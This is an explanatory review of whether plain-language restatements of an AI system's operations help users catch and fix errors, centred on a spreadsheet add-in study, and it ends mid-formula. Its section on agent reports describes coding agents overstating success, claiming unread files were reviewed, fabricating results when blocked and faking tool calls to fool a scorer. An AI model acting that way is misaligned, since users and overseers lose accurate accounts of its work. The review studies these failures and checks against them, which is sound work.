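# Does a plain-language restatement of what an AI system did help users find and fix its errors?

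## What a restatement is and what would count as an improvement

A restatement is a plain-language account of the operations a computer system performed to produce its output. Designers add restatements to systems that turn an everyday request into something a machine can run, such as a spreadsheet calculation or a database query. Restatements can also describe the work of AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system. Designers hope restatements will let people who cannot read code see what the system did, notice mistakes and fix them.

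For *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built an add-in for Microsoft Excel that sent a user's request to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, ran the resulting Python code and showed the output but not the code. One participant had a table of past Super Bowls, the championship games of American football, and asked how many the city of New Orleans had won. The code instead counted the games New Orleans had hosted, using the column "Host City". Either count would be a small whole number, so the figure looked unremarkable. Beside it, the add-in showed a restatement of what the code did: select rows where column Host City is New Orleans, select column Winner, count. The participant changed the filter to select rows where the winner was the New Orleans Saints, the city's team, kept the count and ran the request again. Another participant, who had little or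 no programming experience, recalled of the same task, "immediately, I saw that it picked from the 'Host City'".

Codex is long out of date, and its error rate is no guide to the systems of 2026. The episode is less dated as an example of what helps a reader notice an error. One line of English gave the participant a hint of trouble that was missing from the bare number.

### Other texts that can accompany an answer

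Several other kinds of text look much like a restatement. The entries below show the real restatement for the Super Bowl question and invented examples of the other kinds.

| Kind of text | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | What the system did | Select rows where column Host City is New Orleans; select column Winner; count |
| Justification | Why the answer is right | The table lists every champion, so the count is complete |
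| Plan | What the system will do | Find the games New Orleans won, then count them |
| List of sources | Where the facts came from | League records, table of past finals |
| Confidence score | How likely the answer is to be right | 92% |

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. They compared three types of explanation: trace, justification and strategy. A trace, as the term was used then, follows the program's line of reasoning, so it is the closest of the three to a restatement. A justification argues for the answer, and this type changed the auditors' attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected this to hold in fields where nobody can readily verify a conclusion. Greater acceptance is a doubtful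 improvement in those fields, because a good argument can persuade people to accept a wrong answer as well as a right one.

A plan is shown before the system acts, which matters when the action is hard to undo, but it cannot show whether the system then followed it. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines a spoken e-mail system that mishears "read" as "delete". If the system announces "I heard you say Delete email messages" and carries on, the user may not manage to interrupt in time, whereas a request for confirmation gives the user a chance to say no.

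The Super Bowl table contained the information the participant needed, so citing it as a source would have left the error in place. A low confidence score would have given the participant a reason for caution but no indication of where to look. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes two groups of remedies for overreliance, which is the acceptance of wrong AI output. Some encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, while others use explanations or indications of certainty to help people understand the system and its reliability. A restatement has features of both groups because it describes the system and gives the user something to check against the question.

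*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify the answer. In its main example, someone has to decide whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, they must either solve the maze or trust the AI, but if the AI highlights a path, they can quickly check the answer by following it. Of the 29 experimental comparisons the paper tabulates, five used explanations that allowed such checking, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Most of the others highlighted the features that weighed most in the AI's prediction, which shows how the AI reached its answer but doesn't let a person verify that the answer is right.

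Checking the steps of a spreadsheet query comes close to checking its answer, because the result is right if the steps suit the question and the data are sound. So a restatement of a query can be useful even though it describes a process. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system did, largely irrelevant. They have a point about mazes, where a path is open or blocked however the AI found it. But a user who checks the description of a query without going through the data depends on the description being true.

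### Three meanings of "grounded"

Liu and colleagues call their restatements "grounded", a confusing word because people working on AI use it in at least three ways.

In the spreadsheet study, the restatement corresponds directly and systematically to the operations in the code the system ran. Liu and colleagues add that it starts from something the user actually wanted. They contrast this with a sample request that Microsoft's assistant Cortana displayed, "What's on my calendar tomorrow?", from which users could not tell whether the assistant would also look up a boss's calendar. Such help may be good advice, but it is ungrounded because it has no connection to the operations behind the answer on the screen.

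Writers on chatbots often call an answer grounded when cited documents back it. A grounded answer can still rest on an error. For example, it could cite a sports league's official records but rely on a count of the wrong column.

The oldest of the three uses comes from the psychology of conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define grounding as the process by which people reach a mutual belief that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People do this by exchanging evidence of understanding. In one quoted exchange, a speaker reads out part of a book number, "F six two", the listener repeats it and the speaker confirms it. The theory also distinguishes hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant, and this distinction also applies to machines. In the Super Bowl example, the system received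 the participant's words correctly but chose the wrong column, so repeating the question back would have been accurate but would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

The analogy has limits. Brennan applied the theory to computers but reserved the term "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge. Designers have still borrowed the idea, including Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) in *SQLucid*, an interface for database queries. From here on, "grounded" describes only a restatement that comes from the operations the system actually performed, as in the spreadsheet study.

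### Five conditions for a benefit

For a restatement to help someone find and fix an error, five things have to hold:

1. The restatement is true.
2. It covers the step where the error lies.
3. The user reads and understands it.
4. The user knows what the system should have done.
5. The user has a means to change it.

If any one of these five conditions fails, the benefit can disappear. If the text had described a filter on "Winner" while the code still counted by "Host City", the participant would probably have approved a wrong number more confidently than before. An accurate text can also omit the detail that matters, as "Counted the matching rows" would have done. If the table lacked some seasons, even a full description of the query would not reveal it. Small failure rates also compound. If each condition held independently in 80% of cases (an invented figure), all five would hold in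 only about 33%.

Users may not read a restatement carefully enough to catch an error. Brennan describes a user, Don, who copies his report and then his budget into a directory called "public" that he never created. The system instead writes each copy to a file named "public", so the budget overwrites the report. A later version of the operating system would have asked "Overwrite file: public?" The words "overwrite" and "file" could each have alerted Don to the mistake, but only if he didn't automatically answer yes. Brennan also observes that confirming every command is tiresome when the system usually gets it right. Users therefore have less reason to keep reading restatements as a system becomes more reliable.

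Don's commands were legal, so the computer could not have identified them as mistakes. Only he could know that he wanted two separate files. The spreadsheet user in the study likewise had to know that a host city is not a winner and that the Saints play for New Orleans. The study's instructions gave part of this knowledge by mentioning that each city has its own home team, but people at work usually have no such instructions. For some requests, as Fok and Weld point out about decisions generally, there may be no verifiable answer, so the user has nothing firm to compare the steps with.

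Liu and colleagues made every step editable and added a button beside the steps to run the revised version. Without these features, a user could still have rejected the answer, but fixing it would have meant rephrasing the request, which might not have worked.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of high-risk systems, arrives at a similar list from a different starting point. In this framework, people can notice a problem only if they have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. They can intervene only if they have the capability to act and a feasible intervention is available. Capability includes authority and willingness as well as skill, so an edit button is of little use to an employee without permission to alter the output. The framework makes successful monitoring depend on the quality of the cues, but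 it does not list false information separately. For restatements, it should be listed separately, because the system being inspected also produces the text.

### Detection, repair and rework

A restatement could improve detection, improve repair or reduce rework, and it may do one without the others. Detection is judging correctly whether an output is right or wrong. Repair is changing the request, a step or the output so that the result meets the user's intent. Rework is redoing something that was already right, for instance by starting over when only one step was wrong.

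The New Orleans participant spotted the wrong column, corrected the filter and left the count alone. Someone else might have seen the same mistake, failed to find a wording that fixed it, and discarded the whole request, including the correct count. Rework is a particular danger with a partial answer, which correctly does part of what the user asked and could be completed by a further request. A user who mistakes a partial answer for a complete failure discards the part that was correct.

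The requirement that users accept correct outputs can reverse the conclusion about whether a restatement helps. In an invented example, a user judges 100 outputs, 40 of which are wrong.

| Invented figures | Without restatement | With restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 40) | 20 | 28 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 60) | 6 | 18 |
| Right outputs accepted (of 60) | 54 | 42 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 74 | 70 |

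The user catches eight more errors and still judges worse overall, because twelve more good answers go in the bin.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory for analyzing such cases. It separates sensitivity, how well people can detect errors, from response bias, their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs the user rejects, F is the share of right outputs the user rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Without the restatement, H is 0.50 and F is 0.10, so d′ is about 1.28. With it, H is 0.70 and F is 0.30, so d′ falls to about 1.05, which means the user rejects outputs more readily but is somewhat worse at telling wrong ones from right ones.

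Whether that is a loss in practice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Eight extra catches outweigh twelve needless rejections if a missed error does more than one and a half times the harm of a needless rejection, as it may with a drug dose. It also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. Both rejection rates rose by 20 percentage points, so the extra catches and needless rejections are equal in number when half the outputs are wrong. If only 10 in 100 are wrong, the same user catches two more errors and rejects 18 more good answers. A restatement that helps with an error-prone system could therefore do net harm with a more accurate one, even if users respond to it in the same way.

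These figures don't come from an experiment, but something like the pattern does occur. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a trial in which 400 people attempted logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. They answered alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice with one of three modifications meant to temper their trust. The modifications included a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages, but none was a restatement. They reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly.

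A study in which every output is wrong therefore cannot measure detection. In the invented example, such a study would record a rise from 50% to 70% as a success, and a participant who rejected everything unread would score 100%. Misinformation researchers have run into the same problem. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of attempts to make people resistant to false claims, warns that an intervention may lower the credibility of all information. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* accordingly scores the recognition of real news and of fake news separately, along with general distrust and gullibility. Showing only wrong outputs is still a reasonable way to study repair, which requires an error to fix.

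## How restatements are produced and whether they are true

A restatement helps only if it is true, and how likely that is depends on how it was produced. Some programs analyze the code that ran and turn it into steps. Others attach an English phrase to each grammar rule of a database query language. In today's assistants and agents, a language model usually writes a free-text account of its own work. The first two methods tie the words to the operations, but they cover only operations that someone has written support for. A language model can describe almost anything, but its description isn't guaranteed to match what it did.

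### From code to steps

Liu and colleagues used program analysis for their spreadsheet add-in. Their algorithm parses the Python code into a tree that records which operation acts on which data, then works out the type of each expression, such as a table, a column or a piece of text. It needs the types because the same Python notation can mean different things, which a purely literal translation would describe in the same way. For example, square brackets after a table's name select a column, while square brackets after a column of text can pick out the first character of each entry.

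Next, the algorithm rewrites the code in a smaller language made up of table operations, such as selecting rows or adding a column. This removes Python details that mean nothing to a spreadsheet user. Each remaining operation has a phrase attached to it. When each operation acts on the result of the one before, the algorithm lists them as separate steps. It describes an operation that combines two inputs, such as division, in a single phrase.

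Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary journalist, Sherry, who has a table of twenty astronauts. The column "Space Flight (hr)" holds each person's total hours in space, and "Missions" lists their missions, separated by commas. She asks the add-in to "calculate average mission length". Codex writes code that she never sees, built around one division:

`df['Space Flight (hr)'] / df['Missions'].str.count('STS')`

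Here `df` is the table, and `.str` is a technical detail of the Python library that handles the table. The restatement omits both: *create column "Mission Length"; column "Space Flight (hr)" divided by count "STS" from column "Missions"*.

"STS" is the prefix for American Space Shuttle flights, so the code counts only those flights. For astronauts who never flew on the shuttle, it divides by zero and leaves an empty cell, which makes Sherry suspicious. The error is harder to notice in other rows. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space over one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, an average of 1,653.5 hours. The faulty code would divide by one and report 3,307, which looks like any other number in the column. The restatement reveals the mistake that causes both problems, and Sherry replaces the count of "STS" with the number of commas plus one.

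### From grammar rules to phrases

Database query languages are smaller and more regular than Python, so designers can write a phrase for each rule. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018) uses this method for questions about tables on web pages. The system builds a query by applying grammar rules that combine small pieces into larger ones. The researchers added English to each rule, so the system builds a sentence along with the query. The rule for taking the largest of several values adds the words "maximum of". For a question about when Greece last held the Olympics, the system produces "maximum of values in column Year where column Country is Greece". Berant and colleagues concede that such wording is somewhat clumsy, but they think explicitly mentioning rows and columns helps non-experts.

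Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to SQL, the standard database language, in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*. Their system, STEPS, splits a query into clauses and translates each keyword, so that SELECT becomes "Return" and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". It then puts the clauses in the order the database executes them. An SQL query opens with what to return, but the database has to find and filter the records first, so the written order would mislead readers about the process.

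SQLucid, the database interface that borrowed the idea of common ground, reuses these rules. Tian and colleagues describe the translation as deterministic (the same query always produces the same sentences) and accurate. The accuracy depends on how well people wrote the rules. An error in a rule would recur in every restatement that used it, but a developer could fix them all by correcting the rule once.

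A restatement can be hard to check even when it is true. When the SQLucid team watched three people use STEPS, the participants struggled with descriptions of joins, which merge tables. SQLucid therefore shows an intermediate result for each step. It combines the step with all the earlier ones into a temporary query and runs that on the full database. For a query about the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Honolulu, the first step shows every flight, the second only the flights on that route, and the third the lowest price. Users can then check each sentence against the data.

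The main weakness of rule-based methods is that they can explain only the operations their rules cover. Liu and colleagues' algorithm handled common table operations but not function definitions, loops or other control flow, and in their user study it failed to explain 13 of 159 queries, about 8%. STEPS covers only the SQL keywords that occur in Spider, a benchmark of questions paired with database queries that only read data. Its designers expect new rules to be easy to add, but without them STEPS cannot explain commands that insert or change records, where an unnoticed mistake can do lasting damage.

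### Does the sentence work as a command?

Liu and colleagues' steps had to work as instructions to Codex as well as descriptions of the code, because users could edit and resubmit them. To test this, the researchers generated code from a request, restated that code in words, generated new code from the restatement and checked whether the two programs produced the same output. They call this property round-trip stability.

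When restatements were resubmitted unchanged, the output matched the original for 85.7% of 126 spreadsheet questions drawn from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and for 84.8% of 191 requests from study participants. The code was identical less often (58.7% and 72.8%), partly because Codex sometimes added harmless extra lines, such as a command to print the table. Both samples leave out requests for which the algorithm could not produce a restatement. Even so, about one restatement in seven gave a different result, so a user who corrects one step and resubmits the others risks changing a step that was already right.

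A sentence can work well as a command without being a good description, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the add-in had repeated Sherry's request, "calculate average mission length". Liu and colleagues had set Codex to vary its answers as little as possible, so it would probably have written the same faulty code again, and the request would have passed the test without revealing anything about "STS". A true sentence can also fail the test if Codex misinterprets it. The 85% figure therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, which would require someone who can read the code to compare it with the sentence.

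Matching outputs also don't prove that two queries are equivalent. In an example from Berant and colleagues, the question was in which year a soccer team last played in the USL A-League. One candidate query took the latest year among the rows for that league. Another took the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in a column about a different competition, the Open Cup. Both returned 2004, but their restatements make it obvious that only the first answers the question. The two queries could return different years if the table were updated.

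The wording also has to be a compromise, because the same text is shown to the user and sent back to the model. "String", the programmer's term for a piece of text, was highly effective at steering Codex but meant nothing to most spreadsheet users. Liu and colleagues settled on "text" after checking that the model interpreted it consistently. They also chose "average" over "mean", the name of the Python function. Positions in a list were harder, because Python counts from zero and people count from one. A user who asked for "the item in position 1" could receive the second item. The add-in therefore added one to each position before displaying it and subtracted one before sending it back to the model. The displayed text deliberately differs from the code so that readers get a more accurate idea of what the code does.

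### Accounts that a language model writes

Free text avoids the coverage problem. Tian and colleagues point out that a model such as GPT-4 could write SQLucid's steps, and Liu and colleagues suggest the same for later versions of their add-in. Agents probably need free text. An agent that repairs software may edit dozens of files, run tests and publish the result, and nobody has written a grammar for all of that. When the agent finishes, its underlying model writes a report, normally with access to a record of the agent's actions. The model can still leave actions out, misread the record or add things that never happened.

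In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from a random sample of SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the preceding conversation and the agent's tool logs, and counted a claim as unfaithful if these records contradicted it or did not fully support it. Skipping a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

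To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues analyzed a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of error | Claims (of 339) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items; there were 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy"; the health check concerned the previous version |
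| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed; it had sent the work to the wrong repository |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent stated that a program prints no closing message in a trial run; the user produced a trial run with the message |

Some claims belong to more than one category, and the proportions describe only errors that users caught, but they still suggest that invented actions are not the most common problem. In the "Done" example, the agent had merged the changes, run the tests and sent the work somewhere, but its claim to have delivered what the user asked for was false. A restatement that listed only operations, such as "ran 225 tests, all passed; pushed the branch to the main repository", would have been accurate and would have given a knowledgeable reader a chance to notice the wrong destination. The 37% figure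 therefore overstates how often agents misdescribe the operations themselves, although it is a fair warning about the reports people receive.

Correcting these claims took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time in the admitted cases that Yang and colleagues could trace. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These figures exclude the claims that nobody questioned, which may have caused more work because people went on to build on them.

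Controlled experiments make it easier to see what an agent left out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. Each set of files was small enough for the models to read at once, and the instructions asked each agent to report the scope of its review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

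Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27% it didn't disclose the gap, and in only about 20% did it admit the review was incomplete. After incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports least often (59%) and GPT-5.6-luna most often (96%).

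These reports also concealed important flaws. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished. The study used demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the percentages would probably be lower in easier work.

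A coding agent may report that its program works without having run the final version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, six reports on newly created agents contradicted the records. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The coding agents also edited existing agents. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that produced a working agent, the edited agent misdescribed its own work in at least one test case.

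Agents can resort to fabrication when they run into obstacles. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched sources of information. The agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files without telling the user. Changing the instructions reduced this only slightly.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which also used SWE-chat, found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' much higher figure of 37%, which includes any report with even one unsupported claim, such as a miscounted list. Someone reading an agent's report should expect small inaccuracies often and serious misrepresentation occasionally. Companies now use coding agents so much that even 1.8% is a large number of sessions.

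### Why models misreport

One plausible cause of misleading reports is training that rewards apparent success. If an evaluator sees only a convincing summary, a model can score well by claiming to have finished, and may score worse by admitting that it did only part of the work. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by giving o3 impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

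A false report misstates actions that users can check against the record. Smyth and colleagues point out that this differs from misleading reasoning text, the text a model produces while working toward an answer, which may omit what led to that answer.

### Checking an account against the record

The simplest checks need no second model. Smyth and colleagues identified the lines that appeared in only one file and searched each agent's tool output for them. If none of a file's unique lines appeared, they could treat the agent's claim to have read that file as false. Similar searches can show whether a command ran or how many files changed, but not whether a fix works.

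For broader claims, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to split a report into checkable claims and compare each with the record. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error they had found in admitted cases. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, comparing it with the same model when it had access to the record and was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

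| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |

In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy, while the plain request did not reveal it. FaithDetector can also be too strict. When an agent said an installation command had created a file, FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it. FaithDetector still missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. These figures come from the same collection of conversations that supplied the error types, so its performance elsewhere is uncertain.

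Asking a model for a general verdict is riskier. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges were swayed by an agent's confident closing words, whether or not the task had succeeded. The study compared agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the system. In a set of simulated service tasks, the rate of false success was 44–52% when only the agent acted on the system and 3% when an independent process could verify its actions. The tasks may also differ in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

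Comparing a report with the state of the system can catch errors that a log doesn't reveal. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a code-checking tool reported that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent summarized this as "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The log entry was true but did not support the agent's summary. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to agents that operate websites. The system records what a page should look like before and after key steps, so users can verify those states instead of watching a long replay. In one example, an agent trying to add adults to a hotel booking pressed the "+" button for children. A log entry reading "clicked +" would be accurate, but checking the number of adults on the page would reveal the mistake.

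All these methods depend on a record that the agent has not altered. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log is much better evidence if separate software keeps it where the agent cannot edit it.

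## Recognising a partial answer and building on it

An accurate restatement helps only if it changes what users do next. When an answer is partly right, they can keep it and ask for the missing part, or discard it and start again. The closest evidence on that choice comes from Liu and colleagues' user study of their Excel add-in. People who saw restatements built on earlier answers more often, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker than it appears in the paper. They also didn't finish any sooner.

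### How the experiment worked

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 24 people to two groups of twelve, balanced for gender and for experience with spreadsheets and programming. Fourteen of the 24 described themselves as moderately or highly experienced programmers, probably a much larger share than in most offices.

Both groups used the same add-in, and neither saw any code. The restatement group saw the restated steps in editable boxes. The guidance group had the same kind of boxes, but empty, under the instruction "Describe the task in steps". It also had menus for specifying the expected result (for instance, a single value or new columns, and numbers or text) and a switch for confirming that the request didn't depend on outside knowledge. The switch didn't change what Codex received and was there to make people reconsider their wording.

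Liu and colleagues thought restatements would beat no help too easily, so the experiment compared them with another kind of help, based on published advice about writing requests for language models. In an earlier informal trial, five other people had used a bare version of the add-in. They rephrased a failed request about twice on average before giving up, and when a result was only partly right, they weren't sure whether they were "on the right track". Nobody formally compared restatements with the bare version, though such a comparison might have made restatements look better.

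Participants had about 15 minutes for each of three tasks and thought aloud as they worked. They counted New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, calculated each astronaut's average mission length and checked a list of houses against three criteria. The instructions were deliberately long-winded so that people would have to use their own words instead of copying the instructions.

### Three criteria in one column

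The house task produced the clearest partial answers. Participants had to create a column showing whether each house met all three criteria: it was built in or after 1970, it has a basement, and it has been renovated. Codex often checked only one or two of these, or made three separate columns without combining them.

Errors in such a column can be hard to spot by looking at it. Liu and colleagues published a data table of 24 houses, and counting the rows shows how many houses each version of the column would mark.

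| Criteria the code checks | Houses marked |
|---|---|
| Year only | 10 |
| Year and basement | 5 |
| Basement and renovation | 7 |
| Year and renovation | 3 |
| All three | 3 |

Every renovated house in the table happens to have a basement, so code that omitted the basement condition would mark the same three houses that correct code would mark. Checking the rows would not reveal the mistake until someone added a renovated house without a basement. A restatement, however, would list only two of the three conditions the user had asked for.

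The user would also see from the restatement that the two conditions were right, and so could build on the answer. One participant in the restatement group first asked for all three criteria at once, then asked for only the year. The add-in restated the new code as *create column "good"; column "yr_built" greater than or equal to 1970*, which confirmed that part and gave the participant something to extend. According to Liu and colleagues, people in the guidance group were more likely to disregard answers that seemed partial. These participants tried writing out their own steps or made the request look more like code.

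A restatement could not correct a participant's misreading of the task. One participant asked for houses with a construction year "greater than 1970", and the restatement repeated that condition accurately. But the task included 1970, and one of the three qualifying houses was built that year. Liu and colleagues counted such misreadings as successes because the participant had a clear aim and the add-in met it.

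Some answers came without any restatement. In the astronaut task, Codex responded to one request by writing a list of numbers into the code instead of calculating them. The first three averages were right, but the next two were double the correct values: 407 hours instead of 203.5 for Thomas Akers, and 289 instead of 144.5 for Buzz Aldrin. The code contained no operations for the add-in to describe, so the participant got the numbers without an explanation.

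### Keeping an answer or starting over

To compare the groups, Liu and colleagues labeled the changes people made between one request and the next, using 16 categories. Three are most relevant to partial answers. "Next step" means the user moved on to the next part of the task. "Reduce scope" means the user asked for less than before. "Start over" means the user kept the same aim but reworded the request, reusing little or no text from the previous one. A fourth, "new intent", covers users who asked for something different, for example because they had dropped one approach to the problem.

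| Change (restatement group / guidance group) | Super Bowl | Astronauts | Houses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 3 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 11 / 2 | 19 / 7 |
| Reduce scope | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| Start over | 5 / 2 | 2 / 7 | 1 / 3 | 8 / 12 |
| New intent | 21 / 20 | 22 / 17 | 25 / 17 | 68 / 54 |

Most of the difference in next steps comes from the house task, where partial answers were common. The restatement group started over more often than the guidance group in the short Super Bowl task and less often in the two longer ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the effort of starting over, which is small when the request is one line long and large when several parts already work. On their account, the restatement helped people see which situation they were in, so they dropped bad approaches quickly in the first task and kept good fragments in the other two. The guidance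 group, lacking this information, stuck with hopeless approaches for too long in the first task and discarded useful results later.

One restart from the Super Bowl task fits this explanation well. A participant wanted to isolate the winning city and asked the add-in to "subtract" the team's name from the "Winner" column. The restatement read *column "Winner" - column "Winner team"*, an attempt at arithmetic on words. None of it was worth keeping, and the participant rewrote the request from scratch. The next restatement was harder to use because it described the new code in programmers' notation, as replacing `\b\w+\b` with nothing, which means deleting every word.

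The explanation is a convincing account of how a sensible person would use a restatement, but the counts support it less firmly, because a "next step" doesn't have to follow a partial answer. In Liu and colleagues' example, a participant asked for the number of missions, got a complete answer, and then asked for the hours divided by that number. The participant had chosen to work in small pieces, perhaps because earlier restatements had shown what size of request Codex handled well. That would be an effect of restatements, but a different one from noticing that an answer is incomplete. The connection between next steps and partial answers rests mainly on the researchers' interpretation of what people did and said as they worked.

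There were also only 20 restarts. If each were equally likely to come from either group, a split at least as uneven as 8 and 12 would occur about half the time. The pattern across tasks depends on even smaller numbers, such as five restarts against two. Participants also seem to have done the tasks in a fixed order, so the change after the Super Bowl task could reflect practice as well as task length.

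The interviews suggest that users can also build on an answer by reusing its wording later. Seven of the twelve people in the restatement group picked up wording from the steps. One of them, who had little programming experience, described learning "what words and language and vocabulary it's working with" and adjusting to it. Some of the wording was awkward. For example, a participant in the house task typed "NotEq 0", a fragment of Python's internal terminology that also appeared in the add-in's restatements. Four of the twelve thought successful restatements would be worth keeping as notes for themselves or their colleagues.

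### What did not improve

If restatements reduce rework, one might expect people to finish sooner or with fewer requests. They did neither.

| Outcome | Restatement group | Guidance group |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | All | All |
| Average time for all three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests to first solution, Super Bowl | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Requests to first solution, astronauts | 3.50 | 3.33 |
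| Requests to first solution, houses | 4.50 | 2.42 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For time, p is 0.13, so a gap at least this large would appear in about 13% of such experiments if the two kinds of help were equally fast. But the study is too small for the lack of a significant difference to show that the groups were equal. The 95% confidence interval for the extra time, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about a minute and a half saved to eleven minutes lost. Liu and colleagues also point out that thinking aloud distorts timing.

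Questionnaires on workload and usability showed no significant differences either. With twelve people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, around 1.2 standard deviations, so this one could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The best evidence that people built on partial answers comes from the house task, which had the largest difference in next steps. But this is also the task where the restatement group came closest to doing measurably worse. It needed the most extra requests there, nearly twice as many as the guidance group, and a t-test on the published figures gives p of about 0.06 for that difference.

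More requests can go with less rework, because somebody who accepts a column with two criteria and asks for the third sends an additional request, while somebody who rewrites the whole request may get all three at once. But this explains only part of the gap. To reach a first solution in the house task, the restatement group sent 54 requests in total and the guidance group sent 29, a difference of 25, yet the restatement group made only nine more next-step moves.

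Reading the restatements does not seem to have slowed people down much. Both groups averaged roughly two and a half minutes of total study time per request. The restatement group took longer overall because it made more requests, 159 compared with 134 in the guidance group.

It's hard to say whether this amounts to less rework, because Liu and colleagues didn't record which correct parts people discarded and later rebuilt. "Start over" is an indirect measure and covers only one way of discarding work. "New intent" includes another, dropping an approach, and was no rarer with restatements (68 of 159 requests, or 43%) than without them (54 of 134, or 40%). With restatements, people made more small additions and perhaps restarted less often in longer tasks, but the study doesn't show that this saved them time or effort.

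The perfect completion rate is weak evidence that users could detect errors, because participants decided for themselves when they had finished, and Liu and colleagues did not test how well they could tell right outputs from wrong ones. Several people said the restatements increased their confidence, and one remarked that with use "you get less worried". This is a benefit only if the outputs are accurate enough to justify the confidence.

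### Rechecking the statistics

The article's main statistical claim is that the two groups used different overall mixes of strategies. Liu and colleagues excluded two categories that were possible only with restatements, such as reusing the displayed steps, and compared the other 14. They report a chi-squared statistic of 70.3 with 13 degrees of freedom and p = 7.1 × 10⁻⁷. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the groups did not differ.

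The published counts reproduce the 70.3, but only with an unsuitable formula. For each category, let R be the restatement group's count and G the guidance group's. Then

χ² = Σ (R − G)² / G = 70.3

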